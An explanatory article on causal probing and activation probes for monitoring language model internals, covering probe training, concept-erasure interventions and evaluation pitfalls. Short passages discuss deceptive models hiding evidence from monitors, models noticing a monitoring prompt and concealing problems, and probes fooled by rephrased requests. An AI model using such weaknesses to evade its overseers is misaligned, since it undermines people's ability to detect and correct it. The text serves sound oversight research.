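# Causal probes for real-time monitoring of language model internals

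## What is a causal probe?

A causal probe tests whether a language model uses a piece of information contained in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A small classifier, the probe, predicts some property of the text from the activations. The experimenter then changes the activations to represent a different value of that property and checks whether the model's output changes too. Researchers built causal probes to study grammar in language models, offline and on prepared sentences. The probes that monitor models while they serve users are mostly ordinary ones that nobody has tested by changing the activations in this way.

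The usual example is subject-verb agreement. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar et al., 2026) uses the sentence "The cats run across the yard". After "The cats", a competent model gives "run" a higher probability than "runs" as the next word, and a probe applied to the model's internal numbers at that point outputs "plural". This doesn't show that the model uses the plural signal to produce "run", since it might produce "run" simply because "cats run" is a common pair of words. To test this, the experimenter changes the internal numbers to encode "singular", keeps the words "The cats", and lets the model continue. If "runs" is now more likely than "run", and the change affected nothing else, the model was using grammatical number. If "run" is still more likely, either the model was not using grammatical number or the change failed, and telling those apart is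 a large part of the difficulty with the method.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. Every layer recomputes each token's list, partly from the lists of other tokens. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Researchers also call it an activation, an embedding or a representation.

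Causal probing studies usually test BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. Its base version has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state, so a ten-token sentence produces 120 hidden states, or 92,160 numbers. Any single number may not mean anything to a human reader, so researchers train classifiers to interpret them.

A forward pass is one run through all the layers. At the end, the model converts the last hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. A chat model makes a forward pass for each token it writes. BERT instead fills in a missing word, marked [MASK], from the words on both sides. Because BERT does not write running text, findings about it may not carry over to models that do.

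The layers run in order, so if an experimenter replaces a hidden state at layer 5, layers 6 and up compute from the replacement, and the layers below 5 don't change.

### Reading a state and altering it

An activation probe is a classifier that predicts a property from hidden states, with no test of whether the model uses that property. (Older papers say "probing classifier" or "diagnostic classifier".) In the simplest kind, a linear probe, each number in the hidden state gets a weight. For grammatical number, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, write it as

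P(singular | h) = σ(θ · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, θ the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights come from training on labelled examples, while the language model itself stays frozen.

An intervention replaces the hidden state with an altered one and lets the forward pass continue from there. The notation do(Z = z′) means that the experimenter has set property Z to the value z′, whatever it was before. In the worked example of Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, the subject of the sentence is "boy", the probe reads "singular", and BERT predicts "opens". The experimenter applies do(Z = plural), and the prediction becomes "open". The comparison that matters is between two probability distributions over words:

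P(word | x) and P(word | x, do(Z = z′))

Both distributions come from the same input x, so if they differ, something in the altered part of the hidden state affects the output. Canby and colleagues write do(Z = 0) for concept removal, which deletes the property instead of changing its value. The zero means that the property is absent and is not one of its possible values.

The standard term for an intervention that changes a value is now "counterfactual intervention". Khorasani and colleagues point out that this usage is looser than Judea Pearl's. In Pearl's theory of causation, a counterfactual re-runs the same case with the same random influences, whereas causal probing just swaps one internal state for another.

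A causal probe is an activation probe plus this test. Finding the right alteration and checking that it changed only number are separate problems.

### Why accurate reading is not enough

Researchers train the probe after the language model, and nothing the probe learns feeds back into the model. The probe's accuracy therefore measures how well a property can be predicted from the hidden states, but gives little information about what later layers do with them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats this separation between probe and model as a main limitation of the approach.

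A probe can score well even if the model doesn't use the property being probed. It may detect something correlated with the property, such as word frequency when common words tend to be one part of speech and rare words another. It may detect information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Or the probe may learn the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed in 2019 that probes, especially nonlinear ones, can score well on randomly assigned labels by memorising which word goes with which label. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict the property.

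Reading still matters, because a model cannot use information that its hidden states do not contain. But Lasri and colleagues note that extractability is not sufficient for use. In their study of BERT, interventions pointed to separate codes for grammatical number in nouns and verbs, although the probing results alone could suggest a shared code. Probes recovered nearly all the information about number from nouns and from verbs, and a single probe trained on both did as well.

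Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) give the clearest figures in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained probes for six linguistic properties on BERT's final hidden states, removed each property in turn, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time, which is high because the word itself was visible in the input in this set-up. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions from the hidden state.

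| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities (people, places and so on) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical role (dependency label) | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Phrase starts and part of speech are about equally easy for a probe to read, but removing part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing phrase starts did not lower it. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the accuracy BERT lost when a property was removed. The pattern held when the words were masked, which is closer to how BERT was trained. Removing part of speech then cut accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing phrase starts cut it only from 57.7% to 56.9%.

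To remove grammatical role, the last row of the table, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of the 768 available directions. Removing 738 random directions harmed word prediction nearly as much, so most of the harm would have occurred whatever the directions encoded. This weakens the evidence for counting grammatical role among the properties that matter for word prediction, as they do.

Elazar and colleagues suggest that the phrase-start result may arise because BERT used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needed them by the last one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, add that an unchanged output never proves that information is unused, since the model may hold a second copy or reach the same answer another way. When removing a property does change the output, the result can still be ambiguous.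 Davies and Khakzar (2024) write in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that if removing either of two properties has the same effect on the output, the experiment cannot show which one was responsible.

### From probing classifiers to causal probing

Belinkov traces probing classifiers to two studies from 2015, which trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict properties such as grammatical features. Over the next few years, many groups did the same for sentence embeddings, translation systems and then BERT. Most of this work assumed that if a classifier could predict a property from a model's representations, the model used that property.

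An early exception is *Under the Hood*, by Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018). They studied an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word, and trained classifiers to read from its internal states whether the verb should be singular or plural. For the state that could be read most accurately, the classifier was right 91% of the time when the LSTM chose the correct verb form and 65% of the time when it chose the wrong one. The errors often began at the subject, before any distracting noun had appeared, so they used the classifiers to adjust the states just after the subject. This considerably improved the LSTM's accuracy on difficult sentences. They concluded that classifiers can find features that a network uses.

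Two years later, Elazar and colleagues drew a more pessimistic lesson from the table above. The two findings are compatible. Choosing a verb form requires grammatical number, so a probe for number had a good chance of finding information the model uses. Predicting words in general, however, does not obviously require a marker for the start of a phrase.

*Amnesic Probing* also supplied a reusable procedure. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) restates it as four checks: the model contains the information; it performs worse when the information is removed; it performs worse than when the same amount of random information is removed; and it regains most of its performance when the information is put back. Grammatical role barely passes the third check.

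The same circle of researchers later switched properties instead of deleting them. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) gave BERT sentences such as "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy". The right verb is "is", because the masked word lies outside the clause about the officers. They altered the hidden state to encode that the word lay inside the clause, which should push BERT towards "are" if it follows English grammar. The clause boundary could be read from every layer, but BERT used it as grammar requires only in the middle layers.

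In 2022, Lasri and colleagues listed "causal probing" as one of three established paradigms, alongside training classifiers and testing behaviour. They used the term for any intervention on a model's internals, including experiments that fix the value of a single neuron and train no classifier. Its meaning has since broadened further. The "inference-time causal probing" of Khorasani and colleagues uses no probe and computes the alteration from the model's own output scores. "Inference time" there means that the alteration happens while the model runs and needs no extra training, and does not refer to monitoring.

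### What a monitor of internals is for

Most safeguards on a deployed model check the text of the user's request, the reply, or both. A monitor of internals checks the model's hidden states instead. The main reason to do this, given by Barez and colleagues, is that deceptive reasoning may be detectable in hidden states even when it leaves no trace in what the model writes. They support this with invented scenarios rather than measurements, so they have not yet shown that hidden states contain this evidence. They also list difficulties: choosing which of many features to watch, false alarms on legitimate reasoning that looks suspicious, and models that learn to hide what the monitor looks for.

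Probes also require little extra computation, because the model already has to compute its hidden states to answer. A linear probe on one BERT-sized hidden state adds 768 multiplications and a sum, whereas a filter that is itself a language model has to run its own forward passes. Larger models have longer hidden states, but the probe is still tiny compared with the model.

The word "probe" is used for three tasks that are easy to confuse. Suppose the property being probed for is "this request seeks help with building a bomb".

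In an offline test, the experimenter prepares a set of requests, alters the property in the model's hidden states and checks whether its refusals change. No user is waiting, so the experiment can take days and run the same request many times. This is causal probing in the strict sense, and it produces a finding about the model.

In live reading, a probe scores the hidden states, without changing them, while the model handles a real request. A high score triggers an alarm, a refusal or a human review. The score has to be right often enough and arrive soon enough, but the probe can be useful even if nobody knows whether the model uses the feature behind the score.

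Live alteration, or steering, changes the hidden states during generation to change the reply. One method is to add a fixed list of numbers to the hidden states at every token. A steering mistake is more serious than a false alarm because it alters what the user receives.

The same probe can do all three jobs, but doing one well does not guarantee that it will do the others well. Most evidence on live use comes from ordinary activation probes that read a model as it runs, while evidence on causal probes comes largely from grammar experiments on BERT. Barez and colleagues accept using probes for early detection and for triage before closer analysis, but advise against judging a model's safety from probe results.

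AUROC, one of two measures that recur in work on live reading of model internals, is the chance that a probe scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one. Suppose a probe scores three harmful requests at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones at 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

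The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the monitor flags, and it depends on where the operator sets the alarm threshold. At a threshold of 0.35, the monitor catches all three harmful requests but also flags one of the four harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.6 lowers the rate to zero, but the monitor then misses the harmful request that scored 0.4. The AUROC is 0.92 at either threshold.

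## How is a probe trained to read a hidden state?

Developers use the same method to train activation probes and causal probes to read hidden states. The developer defines a property, collects text labelled for it, runs the language model over the text and stores the hidden states. The developer then trains a classifier to predict the labels from the stored states and tests it on text that was not used in training.

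The definition of the target concept limits how good a probe can be. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations that might lead to significant harm. They concede that this concept is fuzzy, and their probes did worse on datasets where human labellers disagreed more.

Developers usually train a probe on a single layer and have to search for a good one. McKenzie and colleagues used cross-validation to choose layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They split the training data into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. Accuracy rose until about layer 30 and then slowly declined. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) reports the best results about three-quarters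 of the way up the layers of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) recommend saving the hidden states to disk so that one can try many probe designs without rerunning the language model. They use three non-overlapping sets of prompts to train the probe, choose the alarm threshold, and run the final test. The test prompts also differ in kind from the training prompts (some are far longer), because testing on similar text would overstate how well the probe will do in use.

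### Fitting the classifier

The standard classifier is the linear probe, which statisticians call logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here w are the weights and p is the probability that the property is present. Suppose the hidden state after "The cats" had two numbers instead of 768, h = (2, 1), and that a probe for "plural" has w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0. The score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 = 2.0, and sigmoid(2.0) is about 0.88, so the probe gives "plural" a probability of about 88%.

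States with a score of exactly 0 get a probability of 0.5 and form the boundary between singular and plural. Because these weights have length 1 (0.36 + 0.64 = 1), the size of the score is the state's distance from that boundary. The state is 2.0 units away on the plural side, so an experimenter has to move it at least that far to make the probe output "singular".

Training looks for the weights that make the loss small. For one example with label y, which is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, the loss is

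L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The loss here is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13, if the label is plural and −ln 0.12, or about 2.13, if it is singular, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a confident correct prediction. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of (p − y)h from the weights. If the label is singular and the multiple is 0.1, the weights move to about (0.42, 0.71) and b to −0.09, which lowers the probability of plural to 0.81. In practice, each step uses an average over many examples, and training continues until the loss stops falling.

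A probe on Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 weights. With fewer examples than weights, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, including wrong ones. Developers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on held-out text. Some replace the single weighted sum with a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which can fit more complicated patterns but can also memorise more of the training examples.

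### One verdict from many tokens

The formula scores one hidden state, but a conversation has one for every token. Suppose a four-token text gets the scores 0, 4, 1 and −1. The common rules for combining them give quite different verdicts:

| Rule | How it combines the scores | Result | Stored between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | Takes the final score | −1 | Nothing |
| Mean | Averages all scores | 1 | Running total and count |
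| Maximum | Takes the highest score | 4 | Highest score so far |
| Rolling mean | Takes the highest average over any two neighbouring tokens | 2.5 | Previous score, highest average so far |
| Moving average | Averages each score with the previous average, starting from 0, and takes the highest value | 2 | Current average, highest value so far |
| Softmax | Averages all scores, weighting each by e^score | 3.8 | Two running totals |
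| Learned attention | Averages all scores, with weights from a second trained list | Depends on training | Current average and total weight |

A monitor can update all of these as each token arrives. This is least obvious for attention, which seems to need fresh weights for the whole text at every step. Kramár and colleagues show that two stored numbers are enough. If A is the current average, Z the total weight so far, and the new token has value v and attention score s, then

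A_new = A + β(v − A), where β = e^s / (Z + e^s)

If A = 1, Z = 3, e^s = 1 and v = 5, then β is 1/4 and the new average is 2. The shortcut works for a single layer of attention but fails if a probe stacks several layers.

According to *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), attention improves on softmax by separating a token's weight from its score. This separation can also lead to misclassification. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the word "jammer" scored as high-stakes, but the attention weights were higher for "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the text as low-stakes.

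Studies disagree about the best rule for combining information across tokens. For high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues got the best results from attention, softmax and the mean, which performed similarly, while using only the last token consistently did badly. They think judging the stakes requires the whole conversation. But Tillman and Mossing found that averaging the hidden states was substantially worse than using the last one on their tasks. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. Averaging over a reply's tokens and using its last token gave similar results on familiar data, but averaging did better on unfamiliar data. In long texts, a short harmful passage barely changes the mean, so some of the Gemini designs use a maximum instead.

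A probe also has to be applied to tokens in the same way during use as in training. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied probes trained on the last token to every token and kept the highest score, which lowered the AUROC in every case. A developer who wants a score partway through a reply should therefore train the probe on hidden states from the middle of replies.

### Where the labels come from

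Labels from people are the most trusted, but there are fewer of them than labels from other sources. Tillman and Mossing had 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for harassment, violence and other restricted content. Such a collection may not exist for rare or dangerous behaviour, so developers often ask a language model to write the examples.

McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to write and label the messages. When they asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, certain words revealed the label, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages for each, varying the tone, length and language. GPT-4o rated the stakes of every message from 1 to 10, and they discarded those rated 4 to 7 as ambiguous. They also removed messages that a simple word-counting classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial". A probe trained on this data may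 learn what GPT-4o rates as high-stakes, although human labellers largely agreed with its ratings.

The number of examples needed depends on the property. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations. When the prompts used to generate the training data described the test conversations, probes for high-stakes situations on Google's Gemma-3-27B stopped improving at 110 to 170 examples. Probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed 350 or more. They needed more because a reply can fail through refusal, drift or embellishment, and training on one kind of failure does little to help a probe detect another. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation scored an AUROC of 0.98 on the other synthetic kinds, while the equivalent score for instruction-following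 was 0.80. On real conversations, the scores were 0.87 and 0.59, respectively.

A probe can be trained with far fewer positive examples than negative ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports useful probes trained on very few positives and abundant ordinary text. However, the task was spam detection, which is easy for a modern model, and the extra spam that a model wrote for training included near-duplicates.

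### When a probe learns the topic or the wording

A classifier uses whatever separates its two sets of examples. If the harmful requests in the training data are all short commands and the harmless ones are not, detecting short commands separates the two sets as well as detecting harm does.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the hidden state at the last token in seven models, using a public collection of harmful requests and a separate collection of ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same collections, but they caught only between 0% and 43% of the requests in two unseen collections of harmful requests.

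Wang and colleagues then kept the form of harmful requests but removed the harm, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When the same harmless content was rephrased, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had been relying on the phrasing. They also reacted to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless requests such as how to "kill" a Python process.

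Wang and colleagues also found that a classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original test. The test therefore could not show whether the probes were detecting harm or just counting words.

These results come from training sets in which style was correlated with harm, so they do not show that hidden states lack information about harm. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on XSTest, where alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts. The best text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.73 there, while the probes reached 0.88 to 0.93. On prompts from another source, the text classifier scored 0.64 and the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84. The probes used information beyond the words, though less than the original test suggested. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless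 prompts that sounded dangerous.

A lie-detection probe can similarly learn to recognise an instruction rather than a lie, because developers often produce honest and dishonest answers by telling the model to be honest or to lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on data that separated truth from three things that usually accompany it: a likely answer, agreement with the character the model is playing, and obedience to instructions. In the obedience test, the model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe had to compare "(13)", which is true but disobedient, with "[11]", which is false but obedient. Every probe failed at least one of the three tests.

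Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a plain linear probe on better data, and that was enough for it to pass all three tests. The data consisted of simple facts, including answers that conflicted with an instruction. Checkervarty applies the same idea to test data, pairing one prompt with a harmful and a harmless reply so that a probe that recognises only the prompt's topic scores no better than chance.

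### Control tasks

Varied data helps against known shortcuts, but a probe may still memorise the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used random labels to measure this memorisation. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might always be a preposition. No language model has learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They subtracted the accuracy on random tags from the accuracy on real ones and called the difference "selectivity". That word has another meaning for interventions, so "control gap" is clearer.

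| Probe on ELMo, an older language model | Real tags | Random tags | Control gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP is only a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but is far better at memorising, so Hewitt and Liang's comparison favours the linear probe, or at least a much smaller network. The comparison can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had the larger control gap (31.4 against 26.0). Probes may do well on the first layer because it makes the identity of each word easy to read.

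*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task does not resemble language. The task always gives a word the same random tag, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random tags fell substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights, which should not happen if the score depended only on the probe. The control gap is therefore a useful warning sign but doesn't cleanly separate the probe's contribution from the model's.

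Researchers now design controls to test for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states would lead to success on a task. A probe could have scored well by inferring a state's position and predicting the success rate at that position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes at the layers under study beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model.

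### Latent causal probing

*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) analyzes more formally how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the language model, using a structural causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which others. The process that generated the text affects the probe's accuracy by three routes: through the language model's training text, through the labels that train the probe, and through the labels that test it. Only the route through the training text reflects what the language model learned.

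To isolate it, Jin and Rinard imagine a world with different rules. Let M be the real world and M′ the alternative, and let acc(A, B) be the accuracy when the language model learned from world A and the probe's labels come from world B. The language model's contribution is

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

Measuring this would mean training a second language model on M′. But if acc(M, M′) is at least as large as acc(M′, M), the contribution cannot be smaller than

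acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

which requires only a second probe. If this difference is above zero, some of the accuracy must come from what the language model learned. (With the further condition that acc(M′, M′) is at least acc(M, M), the same conclusion holds for a model trained on M′.)

One test of this method used a model with 350 million parameters, trained on a million programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. The training text gave the starting state, the final state and the actions, but not the states in between. After each action, probes had to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock. In the alternative world, "turn right" turned the robot left, "turn left" moved it forward and "move" turned it right. The two worlds are equally hard to learn, so the conditions for the test hold.

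By the end of training, the probes predicted the real states better than the alternative ones. For states six to ten actions into a program, which the model could have seen as end states, an MLP with two hidden layers was about 51% accurate, and the subtraction left about 15 points as the language model's contribution. For earlier and later states, the MLP was about 58% accurate, but the language model's contribution was only about 7 points.

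The result depends on the choice of alternative. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the difference was around zero, which they attributed to the labels being nearly mirror images. A positive result is therefore still informative even though a null result may just reflect a poor alternative. The method also needs a believable alternative world, which many properties don't have. For example, it is hard to say what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

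Latent causal probing uses activation probes and does not alter any hidden states. The "causal" in its name refers to the effect of the training data on the language model.

### Prompted probes and sparse autoencoders

A plain probe reads the hidden states without changing how the model produces them. Tillman and Mossing compared it with two ways of making the property easier to read. One is prompted probing, in which the developer adds a question after the passage, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", runs the model over both, and applies the probe to the last token. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the model gather the relevant information at that token.

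The alternative uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoder had about 512,000 features, with 64 active per token, and was trained on 136 billion tokens, then on 7.7 billion more from chats. Each feature was reduced to its highest value in the passage. The probe was a logistic regression fitted to the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between positive and negative examples.

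They tested all three on GPT-4o, along with a baseline that asked the model the question and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No".

| Task | Source of labels | Test examples (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Experts | 149 / 373 |
| Violence | Experts | 222 / 300 |
| False answers to factual questions | A language model with the answer key | 1,013 / 1,017 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Existing public dataset | 871 / 835 |

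Prompted probing generally needed the least training data. With plenty of data, the autoencoder probe roughly matched it, and even the plain probe could beat asking the model directly. All three probes detected false answers much better than direct asking did. The autoencoder probe did poorly on sentiment when data was scarce, probably because most of that information is at the last token and taking the maximum over the passage adds noise. Combining prompts with autoencoders improved results only slightly further.

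Tillman and Mossing also tested how the harassment and violence probes generalized from English to other languages and from one conversation format to another. In two of these four cases, the autoencoder probe generalized less well than the plain one. The prompted probe did as well as the plain one or better in all four. The full test set had only 149 positive examples of harassment, and fewer remained after it was split, so small differences may be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out a monitor trained specially for the task, though Tillman and Mossing mention that a much smaller moderation model, trained on more data, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods.

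They recommend prompted probing where the operator has enough compute for the model to process the passage again with the question attached. Autoencoder probes suit operators who can do the training in advance but can't add computation to every request. If neither is feasible, they consider a plain probe reasonable, and it may have a safety advantage because it adds nothing to the model's input. A monitoring question alerts the model that someone is checking, and a deceptive model might respond by hiding the problem.

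## How does a causal probe alter a hidden state?

Every intervention replaces a hidden state h with an altered state h′, and the methods differ in how they compute h′. Most use the weights of a trained probe. Interchange interventions copy part of the hidden state from a run on another input, and one recent method uses the model's own output scores. Causal probing experiments apply these methods offline to prepared inputs. Some of the methods are also used for other purposes, such as reducing gender bias in word vectors or editing text as a model generates it.

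The toy example of "The cats" can show what each method does. The hidden state is h = (2, 1), and a probe with weights w = (0.6, 0.8) gives it a score of 2.0, which means "plural". A causal test also needs an output, so suppose the model's score for "runs" minus its score for "run" equals u · h, where u = (−0.8, 0.6). Here the difference is −1.6 + 0.6 = −1.0, so the model writes "run".

### Deleting what a probe detects

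A linear probe's score depends only on how far h extends in the direction w. Concept removal subtracts that part. When w has length 1, as it does here, the altered state is

h′ = h − (w · h)w = (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The probe's score is now 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, exactly on the boundary between singular and plural. The same subtraction gives every other hidden state a score of 0 too, so the probe can no longer tell singular from plural. For weights of any length, the operation is multiplication by the matrix

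P = I − wwᵀ / (wᵀw)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a state unchanged. P is called a projection, and the states that w scores at 0 form the nullspace of w.

After the deletion, the gap between "runs" and "run" is −0.64 − 0.36 = −1.0, the same as before, so the model still writes "run". The probe could detect grammatical number in the hidden state, but the model was not using the information the probe detected.

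One projection is rarely enough in a real model, because several directions can each carry part of the information about a property. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to deal with this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from labelled hidden states.
2. Project all the states onto the classifier's nullspace.
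3. Train a new classifier on the projected states and project again, until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

The directions that INLP finds are at right angles to one another, so a later round cannot undo an earlier one, and a single matrix can carry out all the projections at once. In the toy example, if a second classifier could predict number from the direction (−0.8, 0.6), INLP would delete that direction too, changing the state to (0, 0) and the gap from −1.0 to 0. The conclusion that the model doesn't use number therefore depends on the second classifier doing no better than guessing.

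INLP can delete a lot of a hidden state. Elazar and colleagues removed one direction per label in each round, although a property with two values needs only one direction per round. Over 18 rounds, they removed 738 directions for grammatical role, which has 41 labels, but only 36 for phrase starts, which have two. Much of the damage from deleting grammatical role may therefore come from how many labels it is divided into.

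INLP also removes only what a linear classifier can find. Ravfogel and colleagues first applied it to reducing gender bias in GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. They trained on 7,500 male-leaning words, 7,500 female-leaning words and 7,500 neutral words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

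Removing a property across a whole dataset may not remove it within subgroups. For example, a classifier may be unable to predict gender across a dataset of many professions but still be able to predict it among the nurses. The fairness experiments addressed this by training each round's classifier on one randomly chosen profession.

### Removing fewer directions

Each round of INLP removes the direction that best predicts the property, but removing a different direction may do more to prevent prediction. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state each have mean 0 and variance 1, their covariance is 0.5, and only the first covaries with the property. The best linear regression has weights proportional to (2, −1), because subtracting some of the second number cancels irrelevant variation in the first. If INLP removes the direction (2, −1), what remains still predicts the property, so a second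 round has to remove that too, and nothing is left. Removing only the direction (1, 0) would have been enough, because it leaves the second number, which has no linear relation to the property.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, search directly for the directions whose removal most harms the best possible classifier. Their method, RLACE, solves

min over θ, max over P: Σ loss(yₙ, θ · Pxₙ), with P = I − WᵀW

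Here xₙ is a hidden state, yₙ its label, and θ the weights of a classifier. The rows of W are the k directions to remove, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The experimenter chooses k, ideally the smallest number of directions whose removal makes prediction fail.

For linear regression, the exact solution is to remove the direction of covariance between states and labels, which is (1, 0) in the example. Logistic regression has no closed-form solution, so training alternates between a gradient step that changes θ to lower the classifier's loss on the projected states and one that changes P to raise it.

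A gradient step usually turns P into a matrix that is no longer a projection. The search is hard because even the average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore allows matrices that remove some directions only partially, and after each pair of steps it moves P to the nearest allowed matrix.

Later methods skip the search. Mean Projection, for example, removes the single direction between the average states of the two groups. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that, for gender, this one projection blocks linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbs the remaining information less.

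*LEACE* (2023) calculates the removal that changes the states least on average. In the example with two numbers, an ordinary projection sets the first number to 0, which gives an average squared change of 1. LEACE replaces the first number with half of the second, which is the best linear guess of the first. This reduces the average squared change to 0.75, and the altered state still has no linear relation to the property. *LEACE* shows that the altered states don't have to lie in the classifier's nullspace. *Null It Out* had described the ordinary projection as the least harmful choice, which is true only if they do.

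### Amnesic probing as a complete experiment

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove each property in their amnesic probing experiments on BERT. They measured how each removal changed the accuracy of word prediction and the whole probability distribution over words. For the distribution, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and can reveal an effect even when the most likely word stays the same. Removing coarse part of speech gave a divergence of 3.21, compared with 0.36 for removing the same number of random directions. For phrase starts, both figures were 0.01.

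"Amnesic Probing" also checks whether INLP removed more than the intended property. The test attaches 32 extra numbers to each altered state, with a distinct set for each value of the property, and retrains the word-prediction layer while keeping the rest of BERT frozen. If losing the property explains the damage to BERT's word predictions, restoring it should repair them.

Restoring coarse part of speech and retraining the layer raised accuracy from 61.9% to 97.3%, above the original 94.1%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the extra numbers and the retraining add three to four points even when nothing has been removed. For grammatical role, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so INLP had deleted other useful information too. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that even full recovery would not prove that INLP removed only the target property, because the retrained layer may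 use the restored property to make up for the loss of something else.

### Flipping a property with AlterRep

Deleting number from "The cats" leaves the model with a subject that is neither singular nor plural. AlterRep, the method behind the relative-clause experiment on BERT, makes it singular instead. Ravfogel and colleagues start from the directions w₁, w₂ and so on that INLP finds, and split the hidden state into the part that INLP would keep, h_N, and the parts it would delete. They then flip the sign of every part that lies on the wrong side of its classifier's boundary. For directions of length 1, their two formulas amount to

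h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ

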